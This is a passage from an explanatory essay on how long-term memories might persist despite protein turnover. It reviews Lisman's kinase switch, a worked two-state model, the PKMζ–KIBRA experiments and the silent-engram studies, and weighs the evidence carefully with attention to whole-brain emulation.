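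John Lisman, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, reached a similar idea independently. *Memories of John Lisman* includes his account of working it out on a Florida beach in 1984, while planning a lecture. He reasoned that the nucleus could hardly control thousands of synapses separately, so each synapse seemed to need its own storage device. That device would probably be made of protein, which doesn't last.

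Lisman's solution in *A mechanism for memory storage insensitive to molecular turnover* (1985) is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. This kinase works only when it carries a phosphate itself, and it can then activate other copies of the same kinase. Another enzyme, a phosphatase, removes the phosphates. When few copies of the kinase are active, the phosphatase switches them all off. When many are active, the phosphatase is already working at full capacity and can't remove phosphates as fast as the kinase adds them, so the activity spreads until, in Lisman's example, 74% of the copies are active.

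A strong enough burst of input pushes the kinase past the tipping point, and it then stays active without further input. New copies arrive inactive, but the active copies around them soon switch them on. In Lisman's calculations, the level of activity fell only slightly even when each copy lasted just a few seconds.

### A two-state model

A simpler equation shows the same behaviour. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

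dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

Here *x* is the amount of active protein at a synapse. The first term is the gain, the rate at which active molecules help produce more of them, and it levels off when *x* is large. The second term is the loss through turnover. Time is in units of a molecule's average lifetime, which is 4.3 days if the half-life is three days.

| x | Gain | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
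| 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.4 | Falls to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Balanced, but the slightest push tips it up or down |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | Rises to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | Falls to 2 |

Gain equals loss at *x* = 0 and wherever *x*² − 2.5*x* + 1 = 0, which gives 0.5 and 2. The stable states are 0 and 2, and 0.5 is the threshold between them. The state at 2 could represent a synapse that learning has strengthened, and the state at 0 one that it hasn't.

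The high state survives turnover. After 30 days, only about 0.002 of the original 2 units of protein are left, but *x* is still 2 because the gain has replaced every loss. If half the active molecules vanished at once, *x* would drop to 1 and then climb back to 2.

Suppose something weakens the feedback, so that the 2.5 becomes *b*. The equation x² − *b*x + 1 = 0 has real solutions only when *b* is at least 2. Below that, loss exceeds gain at every positive value of *x*, and the high state no longer exists. If *b* falls to 1.5, *x* drops from 2 to about 1 in ten days. If the feedback then returns to full strength, *x* recovers to 2. But if *b* stays at 1.5, *x* falls below 0.5 after about 20 days, and restoring the feedback no longer helps. After 25 days *x* is about 0.3, and it keeps falling to 0 even with *b* back at 2.5, so the synapse loses the memory permanently even though it has all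 the machinery it had before.

The high state also survives a dose of a protein synthesis inhibitor. If the drug stops the gain completely, *x* is still 1.9 after five hours and 1.3 after 48 hours, so it recovers in both cases. The drug would have to stop the gain for six days to bring *x* down to the threshold.

The equation leaves out chance. With only a few molecules, random fluctuations could carry a synapse across the threshold. In *The stability of a stochastic CaMKII switch*, Miller, Zhabotinsky and colleagues (2005) simulated this for CaMKII, a kinase that is abundant at synapses and forms complexes of about a dozen copies. The length of time the switch held its state grew exponentially with the number of complexes. About 15 complexes could hold it for a few years to a human lifetime, depending on how quickly the enzyme numbers fluctuated.

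### What could maintain the state?

Self-activating enzymes are the most direct version of Lisman's idea. Simulations by Miller and colleagues are good evidence that such a switch could last long enough, and CaMKII does add phosphates to itself. The main difficulty is that the switch needs the right balance of ingredients. Lisman's version still worked with 30% more phosphatase but failed with 50% more.

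Grinfeld and Webb (2009), in *Structural instability in an autophosphorylating kinase switch*, showed that Lisman had calculated the two stable states by assuming a fixed total amount of kinase. In a real cell, turnover makes the total depend on the ratio of production to breakdown. If that ratio is outside a certain range, one of the two states disappears however slow the turnover is, though very slow turnover would make the memory fade slowly. CaMKII has also lost favour for experimental reasons. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose self-renewing complexes of two other proteins, which they have predicted from models but not yet observed.

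Another possibility is a protein that behaves like a prion. A prion can fold into an alternative shape and make other copies of the same protein adopt it, so the shape can outlast any one copy. The leading candidate is CPEB, which binds to messenger RNA and controls how much protein the cell makes from it. The best evidence comes from Orb2, the fruit fly's version. In *Critical Role of Amyloid-like Oligomers of Drosophila Orb2 in the Persistence of Memory* (2012), Majumdar, Cesario and colleagues found that flies with a mutation that hinders Orb2 from clumping formed a memory but lost it within a day or two. For *Cryo-EM structure of a neuronal functional amyloid* (2020), Hervas, Rau and colleagues extracted Orb2 filaments from fly heads. The filaments promoted protein production, which single copies of Orb2 suppress, and seeded further filaments.

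This is a plausible way to keep a synapse strong, but a fly's memory lasting days is weak evidence about a human memory lasting decades. The results in mice conflict. Fioriti, Myers and colleagues (2015) found that removing the related protein CPEB3 impaired the maintenance of spatial memory, while Chao, Tsai and colleagues (2013) found that mice born without CPEB3 had better memory than normal mice. It is also unclear what would stop the altered shape from spreading to neighbouring synapses.

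A memory might outlast most proteins if it were stored in something that barely turns over. One candidate is perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar that surround some neurons, with holes where the synapses sit. Lev-Ram, Lemieux and colleagues (2024), in *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?*, suggest that the pattern of holes stores very long-term memories, like a punch card. They raised mice on heavy nitrogen and then switched them to ordinary food. Six months later, proteins in the nets still contained 5–28% heavy nitrogen, whereas the synaptic proteins, including CaMKII and CPEB, did not qualify as long-lived.

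The team also gave mice prinomastat, a drug that blocks the enzymes that cut the nets. The mice remembered a fear normally after a day but much less well after four weeks. This result is suggestive, but those enzymes also cut other proteins, and the experiment is better evidence about how a lasting memory forms than about what holds it afterwards. Many neurons, including most of the main excitatory cells in the hippocampus, have no such net. The nets' proteins also turn over, since they retained only 2–7% heavy nitrogen after 18 months. The nets could well protect the synapses that store a memory without storing it themselves.

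Finally, a synapse's structure might last without any special memory molecule. According to *What does LTP tell us about the roles of CaMKII and PKMζ*, researchers long presumed that new synapses were simply stable. *Rapid Redistribution of Synaptic PSD-95 in the Neocortex In Vivo* notes that some dendritic spines do stay the same size for months. A contributor to *In memoriam*, a collection of commentaries on Lisman's work, explains how this could happen despite protein turnover. A strong synapse is large, and its many proteins bind to one another, so losing two or three doesn't disturb the rest, and ordinary repair could keep the synapse large.

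Repair may need help from neural activity. If the brain reactivates a memory from time to time, such as during sleep, the same cells fire together and could strengthen their synapses again before the connections fade. The best evidence comes from *Inducible and Reversible NR1 Knockout Reveals Crucial Role of the NMDA Receptor in Preserving Remote Memories* (2004). Cui, Wang and colleagues switched off NMDA receptors in the forebrains of mice for about a month, starting around six months after training. The mice later remembered poorly, even though the receptors had returned by then.

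However, a month without NMDA receptors may disrupt neurons in other ways. Renewal through activity also needs something to hold the memory between reactivations, and could gradually strengthen the wrong synapses. It probably supplements some slower form of storage in the synapse.

### A maintained state

If a memory remains after a neuron has replaced every molecule at a synapse, the memory is a state that successive molecules maintain, not a particular set of molecules. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, compares this to the ship of Theseus, which persisted while its timbers were replaced one by one. An emulation would therefore not need to track which molecules were present when the memory formed.

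An emulation may still need to model molecules. Lisman's switch preserves the proportion of kinase copies that carry a phosphate, and Orb2 preserves the way the protein has folded. Both are molecular states that could survive complete protein turnover, and a map of which neurons connect to which would include neither.

Molecular detail could also matter when two synapses have similar electrical responses. Suppose that, in the two-state model, one synapse is at *x* = 0.4 and another at 0.6, and that their responses are too similar to tell apart. An emulation that copied only those responses might recall the memory correctly that day. Over the next few weeks, the first synapse in the real brain would fall to 0 and the second would rise to 2, but the emulation would lack the information needed to predict which would fall and which would rise.

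## Is any single protein indispensable?

If a self-sustaining molecular switch maintains a memory, disabling the switch should erase the memory even long after training. Protein synthesis inhibitors leave existing copies of a protein working, so researchers have tried to block the action of particular proteins. They have studied PKMζ (protein kinase M zeta) the most, which Todd Sacktor of the State University of New York linked to LTP in the early 1990s.

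PKMζ lacks the segment that keeps most kinases in its family inactive until a chemical signal arrives, so every copy is active as soon as the cell makes it. Neurons keep messenger RNA for PKMζ in their branches but translate little of it until strong stimulation lifts a block. The newly made PKMζ then increases the number of AMPA receptors at the synapse.

Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues argued in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory* (2016) that a molecule that maintains memory should meet two conditions. Adding it should strengthen synapses, and blocking it later should reverse established LTP and erase established memories. PKMζ meets the first condition, since neurons in a slice responded more strongly to the same input when the researchers filled them with purified PKMζ. It is much harder to establish whether blocking PKMζ erases memories.

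### ZIP and the mice without PKMζ

The early evidence came from ZIP, a short peptide that blocks PKMζ's active site. Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) recounts how Sacktor, the neuroscientist André Fenton and their colleagues used ZIP in 2006 to erase rats' memories a day or a month after training. Other laboratories then used it to erase memories of fears and tastes, including a three-month-old taste aversion. Anisomycin had never erased an established memory that the animal was not recalling.

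In 2013, Lee and colleagues and Volk and colleagues separately reported that mice lacking the gene for PKMζ formed and kept memories, and that ZIP still erased them. ZIP must therefore act on something besides PKMζ, so the experiments that relied on it do not show that PKMζ in particular holds a memory.

ZIP may also have cruder side effects. Some researchers found that it was toxic to cultured neurons, and Volk and colleagues found that it weakened synapses that had not been strengthened. Tsokas and colleagues reply that the toxicity appears in cultured cells or at high concentrations, and that unstimulated synapses in their slices stayed stable at the usual dose. They add that ZIP no longer reverses LTP or disrupts memory if another treatment stops AMPA receptors from leaving the synapse. This is weak evidence that ZIP acts through PKMζ, because the same treatment would protect against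 any drug that drives the receptors out, whether or not it acts through PKMζ.

### A substitute in the hippocampus

The knockout mice might have remembered because PKMζ is irrelevant to memory, or because another protein had replaced it. To find out which, Tsokas and colleagues used antisense, a short strand of DNA that binds to the messenger RNA for PKMζ and stops the cell from translating it. In a mouse without the gene, the strand has no target, so any effect would have to be a side effect.

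The researchers tested memory with active place avoidance. A mouse stands on a slowly rotating platform and gets a shock whenever it enters one sector, which stays fixed relative to cues on the room's walls. The rotation keeps carrying the mouse towards the sector, so it has to keep moving away. The next day, with the shock off, they measure how long the mouse takes to enter the sector.

Normal mice that received antisense in the hippocampus before each training session remembered poorly a day later, while knockout mice that received it remembered as well as untreated ones. So PKMζ does matter in a normal brain. However, the groups had 8 to 12 mice, and the difference in how the two kinds of mice responded was only just significant (p = 0.049).

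The likely substitute is PKCι/λ, the closest relative of PKMζ. In normal mice, PKCι/λ levels rise after strong stimulation and return to normal within three hours, but in the knockout mice they were still raised at three hours. ZIP blocks both kinases, which would explain why it worked in the knockouts. The drug ICAP, which blocks PKCι/λ but not PKMζ, impaired a day-old memory in seven knockout mice and had no effect in eight normal mice. The memory test came only two hours after the injection, so ICAP may have blocked recall without damaging the stored memory. Researchers also know little about which other kinases ICAP affects.

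The replacement is imperfect. With shorter training sessions, the knockout mice never learned to avoid the shock sector for more than about half as long as normal mice, though they reacted to the shock in the same way. They noticed when the researchers moved one of two familiar objects to a new place, but not when two of four objects swapped places. Tsokas and colleagues speculate that PKCι/λ, which still responds to signals from recent events, cannot store old information without interference from new information.

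### What keeps PKMζ at the right synapses?

To maintain a particular memory, PKMζ has to stay at the synapses that learning strengthened. It lacks the segment that guides related proteins to the cell membrane, so something else must hold it in place. In experiments on the neocortex, extra PKMζ improved memories that the animals already had. If its location did not matter, the extra PKMζ would have strengthened every synapse in a neuron and blurred those memories. Which synapses stay strong therefore seems to depend on where PKMζ can bind.

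In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (2024), Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues proposed that KIBRA, a scaffold protein, holds the kinase PKMζ at excitatory synapses. Three hours after strongly stimulating one layer of a hippocampal slice, they found more KIBRA and PKMζ close together in that layer, but not in a neighbouring layer whose inputs they had not stimulated.

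They then applied ζ-stat, a small molecule that interferes with the binding of KIBRA to PKMζ. It reversed three-hour-old LTP without weakening unstimulated synapses. When they washed the drug out, the LTP did not return over the next four hours, although after one hour of washing they could induce new LTP at other synapses in the slice. The synapses had evidently lost whatever was keeping them strong, because the LTP should have returned if the drug had only masked their strength.

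The same drug, given in the hippocampus a day after training, made normal mice forget which sector to avoid. They still failed to remember two days later, but could learn the task again. Mice without PKMζ kept their memory, which is good evidence that the forgetting was not a side effect, since a side effect should have appeared in them too.

| Treatment | Target | Normal mice | Mice without PKMζ |
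|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP after training | PKMζ and PKCι/λ | Forget | Forget |
| Antisense before training | New PKMζ | Forget | Remember |
| ICAP a day after training | PKCι/λ | Remember | Forget |
| ζ-stat a day after training | Binding of PKMζ to KIBRA | Forget | Remember |

This table is hard to explain if PKMζ has no role in memory. A drug that simply silenced or poisoned neurons would probably impair memory in both kinds of mice.

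### Pairs, larger complexes and month-old memories

PKMζ and KIBRA molecules each last only a few days in the brain, so their partnership must outlast the individual molecules. A 2025 model by the theorist Harel Shouval with Sacktor's group suggests that simple pairs could not do this. PKMζ is stable when bound to KIBRA but breaks down quickly alone, and every pair eventually separates. A complex of three or more pairs could replace one lost molecule while the rest stayed together. In the two-state model described earlier, active molecules increased production. In this model, they protect one another from breakdown, which slows their loss and can also hold a synapse in a strong state.

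Hsieh and colleagues looked for such complexes using AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts proteins' shapes and how they fit together. It predicted a stable six-part complex made of three KIBRA–PKMζ pairs. In this structure, ζ-stat binds where one pair meets the next, while K-ZAP, a peptide copied from KIBRA, blocks the contact within each pair.

K-ZAP erased month-old memories in the 2024 study. In later work, Hsieh and colleagues injected ζ-stat into the hippocampus four weeks after training and tested the mice two days after the injection, when the drug should have been gone. The five treated mice had lost the memory, while the five controls had kept it. A version of K-ZAP with one altered amino acid, which should bind poorly, had no effect on a day-old memory. That comparison also had five mice per group, and four of the controls came from earlier experiments.

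The loss of a four-week-old memory supports the importance of the bond between KIBRA and PKMζ, but nobody has yet seen the six-part complex in a synapse. Rudy, a neuroscientist at the University of Colorado, therefore goes too far in concluding that "Crick's solution has been achieved". On the 2024 paper's interpretation, ζ-stat prevents the two proteins from pairing at all, and the memory loss fits that account just as well.

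Further AlphaFold 3 predictions raise a difficulty for the theory. Amoah, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3*, modelled KIBRA with related kinases from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. In their models, part of KIBRA sits in the kinase's active site, where it would probably stop the kinase from working, but the theory requires the kinase to stay active while KIBRA holds it in place. In living slug neurons, some altered forms of KIBRA still bound a kinase but failed to protect it from breakdown, so binding alone is not enough to protect it, though these neurons contained far more of both proteins than usual. Other proteins may normally help to keep the kinase active, but neither the theory nor the predicted structures explain how it stays active while bound to KIBRA.

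### Removing both kinases

If PKCι/λ replaces PKMζ in knockout mice, removing both should leave them without long-term memory. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) removed PKCι/λ in adult mice, because mice that lack it from conception die as embryos. They bred mice that lacked PKMζ and had a PKCι/λ gene that an added enzyme could cut out, then used a virus to deliver the enzyme to the hippocampus.

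Three weeks later, PKCι/λ had fallen to about 20% of its level on the untreated side of the brain. Stimulation still produced LTP in slices from the treated side, but the LTP faded within an hour or two, even after a stronger stimulation protocol. In slices from the untreated side, LTP lasted for at least the three hours of recording.

For the memory test, eight mice received the enzyme on both sides and eight received a harmless virus. All had three daily sessions of place avoidance. Both groups learned to avoid the shock during the first session, so the treated mice could sense the shock, move normally and remember for minutes. Only the controls retained what they had learned from one day to the next. In the final test, the treated mice entered the shock sector about as soon as they had before any training.

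This is the strongest genetic evidence so far that lasting spatial memory needs at least one of the two kinases. It does not show that the kinases maintain a memory once it has formed. The researchers removed PKCι/λ three weeks before training, so the treated mice may never have turned their short-term memory into a lasting one. To test maintenance with this method, researchers would have to let a memory form, then remove the gene and wait for the remaining protein to disappear. For now, the evidence for maintenance comes from experiments with drugs given after training, mainly ζ-stat and K-ZAP.

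The reviews published with the paper by Tsokas and colleagues raised several other problems. One reviewer pointed out that the lack of difference in short-term memory between the groups could mean that neither had learned. The researchers responded by showing that each group improved during the first session. Some of the LTP recordings were not blind, because the control virus made cells glow visibly in the slice.

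Another reviewer objected that the first version contrasted persistent kinase activity with lasting structural changes at synapses. The two could easily work together, for instance if the kinase keeps enlarged or additional synapses in place. The researchers accepted this and removed the contrast from their introduction. In 2016, they had suggested that PKMζ might only start or temporarily support structural changes that later last without it. The oldest memories anyone had tested by then were one to three months old, which leaves open whether a memory that lasts for decades needs the kinase throughout.

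### How independent is the evidence?

Sacktor, Fenton and their collaborators did most of this work, including the antisense, ζ-stat, K-ZAP and double-knockout experiments. Rudy also co-authored the double-knockout paper. The behavioural groups are small because the team expected all-or-nothing effects. A group of five mice is enough to detect the complete loss of a memory, but it gives little information about partial loss, and one unusual animal can change the result.

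Other laboratories support parts of the account. *Distinct Roles of PKCι/λ and PKMζ in the Initiation and Maintenance* (2016) similarly concluded that PKCι/λ helps start LTP and PKMζ helps maintain it. Amoah and colleagues report that in slug neurons, disabling related kinases two days after a synapse had strengthened reversed the change. *KIBRA repairs synaptic plasticity and promotes resilience to tauopathy-related memory loss* reports that in cultured neurons, a harmful form of the protein tau blocked the usual rise in PKMζ after stimulation, and a fragment of KIBRA restored it. Another laboratory led that study, though Sacktor was a co-author.

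The evidence that KIBRA matters for memory is broader. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (Volk, 2026) reviews studies from several laboratories in which removing or reducing KIBRA in adult rodents impaired spatial memory. This support is notable because Volk was lead author on one of the 2013 papers that cast doubt on PKMζ. In people, a common variant of the KIBRA gene has a tiny effect, accounting for 0.5% of the variation in memory for events across 17 samples with 8,909 participants.

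However, KIBRA also binds proteins that move AMPA receptors, and losing it impairs both the strengthening and the weakening of synapses. These studies therefore don't show that memory depends on its bond with PKMζ. Independent laboratories still need to repeat the crucial test of breaking that bond weeks after training to see whether the memory disappears permanently.

Outside scientists disagree about how much the existing results prove. Karl Peter Giese of King's College London told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 paper made "a very convincing case" that memory storage needs the interaction. David Glanzman of the University of California, Los Angeles, was more doubtful. His group once thought that blocking a similar kinase in sea slugs had erased a memory, but later brought the memory back. During the two days of forgetting after ζ-stat, the memory may likewise persist as a silent engram,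 which natural cues can no longer activate.

### CaMKII, a protein for getting started

CaMKII, the kinase Lisman proposed as the self-sustaining switch, shows how a protein can be vital to memory without maintaining it. The activity that matters for memory seems to come early. The double-knockout paper concludes that CaMKII's enzyme activity is crucial for starting LTP but not for continuing it, citing Tullis and colleagues (2023) and a review by Bayer and Giese (2025).

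CaMKII also seems to help start LTP structurally, by binding to other proteins at the synapse. A drug that blocks only its enzyme activity would leave this function intact. Results with such drugs are therefore evidence against Lisman's switch, which depends on enzyme activity, but they can't rule out a later structural role for CaMKII. CaMKII does not appear to be the substitute for PKMζ, since neither its amount nor its phosphorylation changed when Tsokas and colleagues removed PKMζ from adult mice.

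### What substitution shows

Removing PKMζ from those adult mice did raise the level of PKCι/λ. A week after training, PKMζ in one layer of the hippocampus was at about 25% of the level in untreated mice and PKCι/λ was at about 400%, yet the mice remembered equally well. A brain can therefore form and keep a similar memory with a different mix of proteins. This suggests the content of the memory does not depend on anything unique to PKMζ. Both kinases strengthen synapses, and the memory probably depends on that shared effect.

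A similar replacement seems to occur in short-term memory. Blocking PKCι/λ in normal mice prevents even early LTP, but the double-knockout mice still had early LTP and short-term memory. Some other molecule must have replaced PKCι/λ, and Tsokas and colleagues suggest it was another member of the same kinase family. Slugs use different members of the family to maintain different forms of synaptic strengthening.

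Other proteins can't always fully replace PKMζ. Mice without it don't develop LTP in the prefrontal cortex, perhaps because PKCι/λ is not available there to take its place. The knockout mice also have trouble with harder tasks, which shows that two proteins can do roughly the same job with different results.

The replacement in these experiments also always took place before training. Normal mice have PKCι/λ as well as PKMζ, but PKCι/λ did not rescue their memories when ζ-stat separated PKMζ from KIBRA. An existing memory may therefore depend on the particular protein that has been maintaining it, even though another protein could have maintained it from the start.

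At least for spatial memory in the hippocampus, some protein seems to be needed to keep the right synapses strong. PKMζ normally does this, but it is not the only protein that can. An emulation would have to reproduce the effect on each synapse, including any differences in how the synapse behaves depending on which protein maintains it. It would not need to include PKMζ merely because a mouse's brain normally does.

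## Does blocking protein synthesis destroy a memory or only make it unreachable?

An amnesic animal may have lost a memory, or it may still have the memory but be unable to recall it. An ordinary memory test can't distinguish these cases, because in both the animal behaves as if it had never learned. Engram labelling allows a better test. Researchers label the cells that are active during training, cause amnesia with a protein synthesis inhibitor, and then activate the labelled cells directly. If the animal then shows the learned response, some trace of the training must have survived the drug.

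### Recall by light in amnesic mice

Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran this test in 2015. They used the *c-fos* method described earlier so that blue light could later activate the dentate gyrus cells that had been active during training. The mice received foot shocks in chamber B and, immediately afterwards, an injection of saline (ten mice) or anisomycin (eight mice).

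A day later, the saline mice froze when they returned to B, and the anisomycin mice froze much less (p < 0.005). On the second day, the team put both groups in a different chamber, A, for twelve minutes, with the light on for two of the four three-minute periods. Both groups froze by similar amounts while the light was on, and neither froze while it was off. On the third day, the anisomycin mice were still amnesic in B, so the light had triggered the memory without restoring their ability to recall it there.

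Eight more mice visited B without a shock, and light did not make them freeze, whether they had received saline or anisomycin. With groups this small, the team could have missed a moderate difference between the shocked groups, but they found the same basic result when they caused the amnesia with cycloheximide, when they labelled cells in hippocampal region CA1, and when they labelled amygdala cells in mice that had learned to fear a tone.

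Light also triggered freezing in mice whose reconsolidation had been disrupted. The team reminded 22 mice of the shock chamber two days after training and gave half of them anisomycin. The treated mice froze less in the chamber the next day, but light still made them freeze a day later. The amnesia that follows a reminder and an inhibitor may therefore also be a failure to access the memory.

### What the drug removed and what it spared

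To see what anisomycin had changed, the team recorded from labelled dentate cells and their unlabelled neighbours a day after training, while stimulating the fibres that bring signals from the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input. In mice given saline, the labelled cells had more dendritic spines than their neighbours and responded more strongly. AMPA receptors also contributed more to their response relative to NMDA receptors, which is a standard sign of a strengthened synapse. In mice given anisomycin, labelled and unlabelled cells did not differ in synaptic strength or number of spines.

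The result was different for the dentate cells' outputs, which carry signals to CA3, the next region of the hippocampus. When the team stimulated the outputs of labelled dentate cells, labelled CA3 cells were more likely to respond than unlabelled ones, and anisomycin did not change this difference.

In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2017), Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues from the same laboratory then tested how long the hidden memory lasts. Activating the labelled dentate cells with light made amnesic mice freeze two, five and eight days after training, in groups of 8 to 12. At all three times, it also reactivated labelled cells in CA3 and the amygdala about as often as in mice given saline. They called an engram in this state silent because light can activate it but natural cues cannot.

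The light had to be fairly strong. At a quarter of the laser's power, nine saline mice froze but eight anisomycin mice did not. The weak light activated the labelled dentate cells equally well in both groups, but fewer labelled cells responded in the CA3 and amygdala of the amnesic mice. At half or three-quarters power, the two groups looked the same.

The team also tried to restore natural recall. They infused anisomycin into CA1 only, and made the labelled cells there produce a permanently active form of PAK1, an enzyme that promotes spine growth. By five days after training, spine density had returned to normal. The 15 treated mice froze more than 15 amnesic controls, but only in the training chamber. According to MIT News' *MIT neuroscientists build case for new theory of memory formation*, the treated mice froze as much as mice whose memories had formed without interference, which in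 this experiment was 34% of the time.

### The argument for storage in connections

Tonegawa's group concluded that the brain stores a memory in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that newly made protein makes the memory accessible.

1. Anisomycin after training prevents natural recall, and it also prevents the lasting increase in synaptic strength and spine density in engram cells.
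2. Activating those cells with light still produces the learned response, so the information behind the response is still in the brain.
3. That information cannot lie in the increased strength or the extra spines, because the drug has removed them.
4. The preferential connections between engram cells are still there, and they last as long as light-driven recall does.
5. The connections therefore hold the memory, while the added strength lets natural cues reach it.

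In a short account of the work for general readers, Ryan suggests that a brain might be organised like this because changes in synaptic strength would let an animal quickly and reversibly make a memory more or less accessible without losing it.

The claim that something survives is well supported. The claim that connections store the memory is weaker, because the team measured strength and connectivity at different synapses. The lost strength was at the synapses coming into the dentate cells. Light makes these cells fire directly, so it bypasses those synapses and its effect depends on the outgoing ones. There, the team counted how many CA3 cells responded, which is a poor measure of how strong each connection was. The outgoing synapses could have kept some of their added strength.

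The measurements also came only after training. CA3 cells that already received input from the active dentate cells would have been more likely to fire during training and so to be labelled. Some of the preferential connectivity between labelled cells could therefore have existed before training.

Roy and colleagues tried to show that the connections cause the recall. They used tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from releasing neurotransmitter, to block the output of the labelled dentate cells. Light then no longer produced freezing in either group of 12 mice, whereas blocking the labelled cells upstream, in the entorhinal cortex, made no difference. This confirms the route the signal takes. But blocking the dentate gyrus's only output would stop light-driven recall wherever the memory was stored. Saline-treated mice with this output blocked also remembered the chamber normally, so natural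 recall can use another route.

### Does the light supply what the brain has lost?

A more basic objection is that the experimenters may be putting back information that the brain no longer has. In natural recall, the brain has to find the right cells from the sight and smell of a chamber. In the experiment, the cells that took part in learning are already labelled, and the light activates them all at once.

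This is a lot of information. In one of Roy and colleagues' experiments, about 6.3% of dentate cells carried the light-sensitive channel. If a fraction *p* of cells carry it, the number of bits per cell needed to specify which ones they are is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.063, this comes to 0.34 bits per cell, or about 34,000 bits per 100,000 cells. The channel is itself a protein that the cell makes because of the training. In a sense, the experimenters have added a second record of the event, made of new protein, to a brain whose own record they have disrupted.

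The label does not account for the whole fear response, however, because only dentate cells carried the channel in the behavioural tests. Their activity had to reach the cells that produce fear through whatever connections the brain still had. The labels in CA3 and the amygdala were only a dye for counting cells.

Activating cells that were active during a shock is also not enough to make a mouse freeze. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a newer label that marks CA1 cells only if they are active during a flash of light, so the researchers could choose when to mark them. Cells marked during the shocks later produced freezing when reactivated. But when mice were shocked as soon as they entered the chamber, too early to learn to fear it, reactivating the cells marked during the shock had no effect.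 Learning must have changed what those cells could trigger. These mice had not received an inhibitor, but the result makes it likely that the freezing light triggers in amnesic mice also depends on a learned link to fear.

The result that is hardest to explain away comes from a test without light. Ryan's team labelled cells while mice explored a harmless chamber, A, and then gave 11 of them anisomycin and 11 saline. Later they gave the mice shocks while light activated the labelled cells. Both groups afterwards froze equally in A, but not in another chamber, B. Mice that received the shocks without the light froze in neither. The light had determined which cells were linked to the shock, but at the test the chamber itself had to activate those cells.

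Some ability to activate the right cells in response to the place had therefore survived the anisomycin. This may not have been a memory, since a mouse's wiring before training could send the same sights and smells to many of the same cells. Activating the cells with light may also have strengthened their incoming synapses. Even so, the label only identified the cells. The link from those cells to fear was still in the brain, so the objection can't be that the label supplied everything.

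### How much of the memory survives?

Freezing could mean that a mouse recalls the chamber, or only that it feels afraid. Ryan's team also found that amnesic mice avoided a zone where the light came on. This shows that the light can guide an action, but not that the mice recall a place. The experiment with chambers A and B gives more specific evidence, because the mice had to treat two places differently.

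*Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* compared brain activity during natural recall and recall triggered by light in mice that had not received a protein synthesis inhibitor. The two patterns correlated, but light activated only some of the regions that natural recall did. Light may therefore produce a less complete version of the memory even in a healthy animal. Nobody has shown that an amnesic mouse recovers details such as the order of events.

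### Incomplete inhibition

The drug may also have left part of the memory intact. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the dose of anisomycin was moderate because the labelled cells had to keep making channelrhodopsin. Ryan's team suspected that the amnesia was incomplete, since returning the animals to the training chamber still reactivated labelled cells more often than expected by chance.

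A simple example shows how light could recover a weakened memory. Suppose a CA3 cell fires when its total input reaches 10 units, and ten labelled dentate cells connect to it. Each connection contributes 2 units with full consolidation and 1 unit with anisomycin.

| What activates the dentate cells | Number active | Input after normal consolidation | Input after anisomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak light | 6 | 12, so the cell fires | 6, so it stays quiet |
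| Strong light | 10 | 20, so the cell fires | 10, so it fires |

This matches the effect of laser power, and a natural cue that activated only six of the cells would fail in the same way as weak light. But strong light would also activate unrelated CA3 cells if their connections were just as strong. For the memory to stay specific, some difference between the right connections and the wrong ones must survive. The wrong ones may not exist, or they may only be weaker.

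Tonegawa told MIT News that the lasting pattern could arise when a new connection forms or when "a pre-existing connection is strengthened during encoding". Such strengthening can begin without new protein, and in the slices of Villers and colleagues it also lasted for hours without it. It is unknown whether strengthening could last eight days without new protein in a living mouse. If it can, the silent engram is partly a pattern of connection strengths, and storing a memory in connections is much less distinct from storing it in their strengths.

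Stronger treatments seem to remove more of a memory. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams* (2018), Kareem Abdou and colleagues produced what they considered complete amnesia for a feared tone. Stimulating the auditory inputs to the amygdala with light then failed to bring the fear back, and they concluded that the engram no longer existed in that circuit. Kim and colleagues likewise reported that combining anisomycin with cycloheximide impairs artificial as well as natural recall.

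These results are the best evidence against the view that new protein matters only for access. But Ryan's team at MIT made the engram cells fire directly, whereas Abdou and colleagues stimulated fibres leading into the amygdala, so the signal had to cross the synapses that the treatment should have weakened. If an inhibitor is strong enough to interfere with the label, light could also fail to activate the cells because they lack the channel.

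Abdou and colleagues also showed that a list of cells is not always enough to identify a memory. Mice learned to fear a 7 kHz tone and a 2 kHz tone five hours apart, and the two memories shared neurons in the amygdala but used different ones in the auditory cortex (Medical Xpress, 2018). Weakening the synapses specific to the 7 kHz tone removed the fear of that tone but not of the other. An emulation with the right cells but the wrong synaptic strengths would confuse the two memories. The experiment doesn't settle whether the 7 kHz memory was gone, because a tone that can't reach its engram would also fail to cause fear.

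The most direct test of any theory of memory storage would be to create the proposed pattern in an animal that never had the experience and see whether it remembers. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this mimicry and finds very little evidence that it is possible. So far, the light experiments show that an animal that seems amnesic after a standard dose of anisomycin can still have a usable memory trace, but not that the trace would survive if protein synthesis stopped completely.

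### A rival account of the lost access

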